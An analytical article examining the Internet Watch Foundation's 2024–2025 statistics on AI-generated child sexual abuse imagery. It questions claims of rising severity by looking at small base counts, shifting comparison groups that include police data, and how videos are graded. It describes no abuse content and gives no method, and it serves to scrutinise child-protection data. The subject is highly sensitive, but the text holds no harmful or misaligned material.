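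The IWF has supported this claim with three sets of figures, and none of them shows a steady rise in severity.

For videos, the IWF reports increases from 2024 to 2025 of more than 550-fold in Category A, 120-fold in Category B and 180-fold in Category C. Dividing the 2025 counts by these multiples gives about four Category A videos in 2024, eight in Category B and one in Category C, matching the total of 13 that analysts found. The multiples are accurate but are a poor measure of severity because the 2024 counts were so small. If one more of the 13 videos had been Category A, the increase in that category would have been about 450-fold. The 180-fold increase in Category C started from a single video, and the category still made up only about 5% of AI videos in 2025.

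The share of AI videos in Category A also fell during 2025. In July, the IWF's *Full feature-length AI films of child sexual abuse will be ‘inevitable’* (2025) reported that 1,006 of the 1,286 AI videos from the first half of the year were Category A, or 78%. Subtracting these from the annual counts leaves about 1,227 out of 2,154 in the second half, or 57%. Analysts found more Category A videos in the second half, but the number of less severe videos they found more than tripled, from 280 to about 927.

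In the July statement, a senior analyst said the categories of offence were becoming more extreme as the technology improved. That may have been true of the change since early 2024, when AI videos were crude and rare. The grades did not become more severe over the rest of 2025, but the videos may still have become longer and more realistic, which the grades do not measure.

The November 2025 figures cover images and videos together. From January to October 2025, the IWF found 3,086 Category A items, up from 2,621 in the same months of 2024, and their share of AI material rose from 41% to 56%. These percentages imply that the total number of AI items fell from about 6,400 to 5,500. If the total had stayed the same, the share would have risen only to 48%, so about half of the increase came from finding fewer items in the lower categories.

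Most of the rise had disappeared by the end of the year. The annual figures work out to about 3,290 Category A files out of 8,029. If the November count covered the same kinds of file, the last two months added roughly 2,500 files, of which about 200 were Category A. A few large sets of Category C images could have caused this, or the IWF may have revised its earlier counts. In either case, 56% is not a reliable figure for 2025.

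The full-year shares for 2024 and 2025 allow a better comparison. The non-AI shares for 2024 in the table below are estimates, calculated by removing the 2025 files from the IWF's two-year percentages.

| Share in Category A | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI images | 39% | 23% |
| Non-AI images | about 28% | 15% |
| AI videos | 4 of 13 | 65% |
| Non-AI videos | about 50% | 43% |
| All AI files | 39% | about 41% |
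| All non-AI files | about 30% | about 18% |

The overall share of AI imagery in Category A hardly moved because two large changes cancelled out. AI images became much less severe, with the number in Category A falling from about 2,750 to 1,050. Over the same period, the hotline went from finding almost no AI videos to finding thousands, most of them in Category A. Creators may have moved their most severe material to video, or analysts may have found different collections.

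The gap between the Category A shares of AI and non-AI files widened from roughly 9 percentage points to 23, mostly because the non-AI share fell by about 11 points. The AI share rose by about two points.

### A comparison group that changes from year to year

The fall in severity among non-AI images probably does not reflect a change in child sexual abuse itself. Category C rose from 29% of all criminal images in 2024 to 50% in 2025, but the IWF says the mix of categories depends partly on which websites and police data its staff review. One assessor writes that some sets of Category C images are large enough to influence the IWF's data, and that many of these sets come from the police database.

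Only the non-AI group includes police files, so a large police collection of Category C images would lower the share of non-AI images in the more severe categories. AI images would then look more severe by comparison, even if they had not changed.

The Category A share is only slightly higher for AI images than for non-AI images, so this matters. In 2025, 23% of AI images were Category A, a lower share than for non-AI images in 2024. The video result is more reliable because 65% of AI videos were Category A, well above the non-AI share in either year. Comparing only files from web reports would be fairer for both images and videos, but the IWF's severity pages do not separate those files from police material.

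The same assessor says many Category C images are stills from videos that go on to reach Category A or B. One recording can therefore add a single file to the Category A videos and dozens to the Category C images. Some of the lower severity of non-AI images may reflect how people cut up and share recordings rather than what the recordings contain.

### The IWF's explanation

The IWF says the difference between AI and non-AI videos highlights a concern that AI tools are "enabling the creation of significantly more severe content", often from real images of victims. This is plausible because filming Category A abuse requires somebody to commit it, while generating such imagery does not.

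The IWF's best support for this explanation comes from one of its analysts, who writes that AI videos of known victims often depict worse abuse than the original imagery of the same child. Comparing imagery of the same child avoids most of the problems with police data and search choices. However, the IWF has not published a count of these cases, so it is unclear how common they are among the 3,443 videos.

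In an IWF statement in January 2026, chief executive Kerry Smith said the rise in Category A videos showed "the kind of things criminals want". Analysts find only the videos that people chose to share in places the hotline can search. People may share their most severe material more readily or keep it private, and analysts cannot tell which from the grades. Category C accounted for 64% of AI images, which suggests that demand is not limited to the most severe material.

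The IWF gives each video one grade regardless of its length, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. If AI videos are generally shorter, they reach Category A more often despite having less footage, and the true difference in severity is larger than 22 points. But a short AI clip counts as much as a long recording, so the percentages do not measure the amount of severe footage. The IWF does not give typical lengths for either group.

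The non-AI group is all criminal videos without an AI label, so it also contains AI files that nobody labelled. The IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) makes this easy to overlook by describing the 43% as the share for "videos involving real children". That description also doesn't distinguish the two groups, because many of the labelled AI videos depict real children too.

Even many missed AI videos would be unlikely to reverse the video result. If the hotline missed as many AI videos as it labelled, and 43% of the missed ones were Category A, the Category A share for all AI videos would be 54%, still 11 points above the non-AI share. If the missed videos were as severe as the labelled ones, removing them from the non-AI group would lower that group's share to about 42% and slightly widen the gap. The result would reverse only if there were many missed videos and they were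 much less severe than the labelled ones.

The grades also do not measure harm. An assessor quoted by the IWF says Category A material does not always affect staff most, and that a distressed child or a familiar victim can make an image feel severe whatever its grade.

### Sex and age

Girls appeared in 97% of AI images in 2025 and 77% of non-AI images, according to the IWF. The most common age group was 7 to 10 in AI images, at 44%, and 11 to 13 in non-AI images. These figures exclude videos and grids of several images. The IWF cautions that some children may appear repeatedly.
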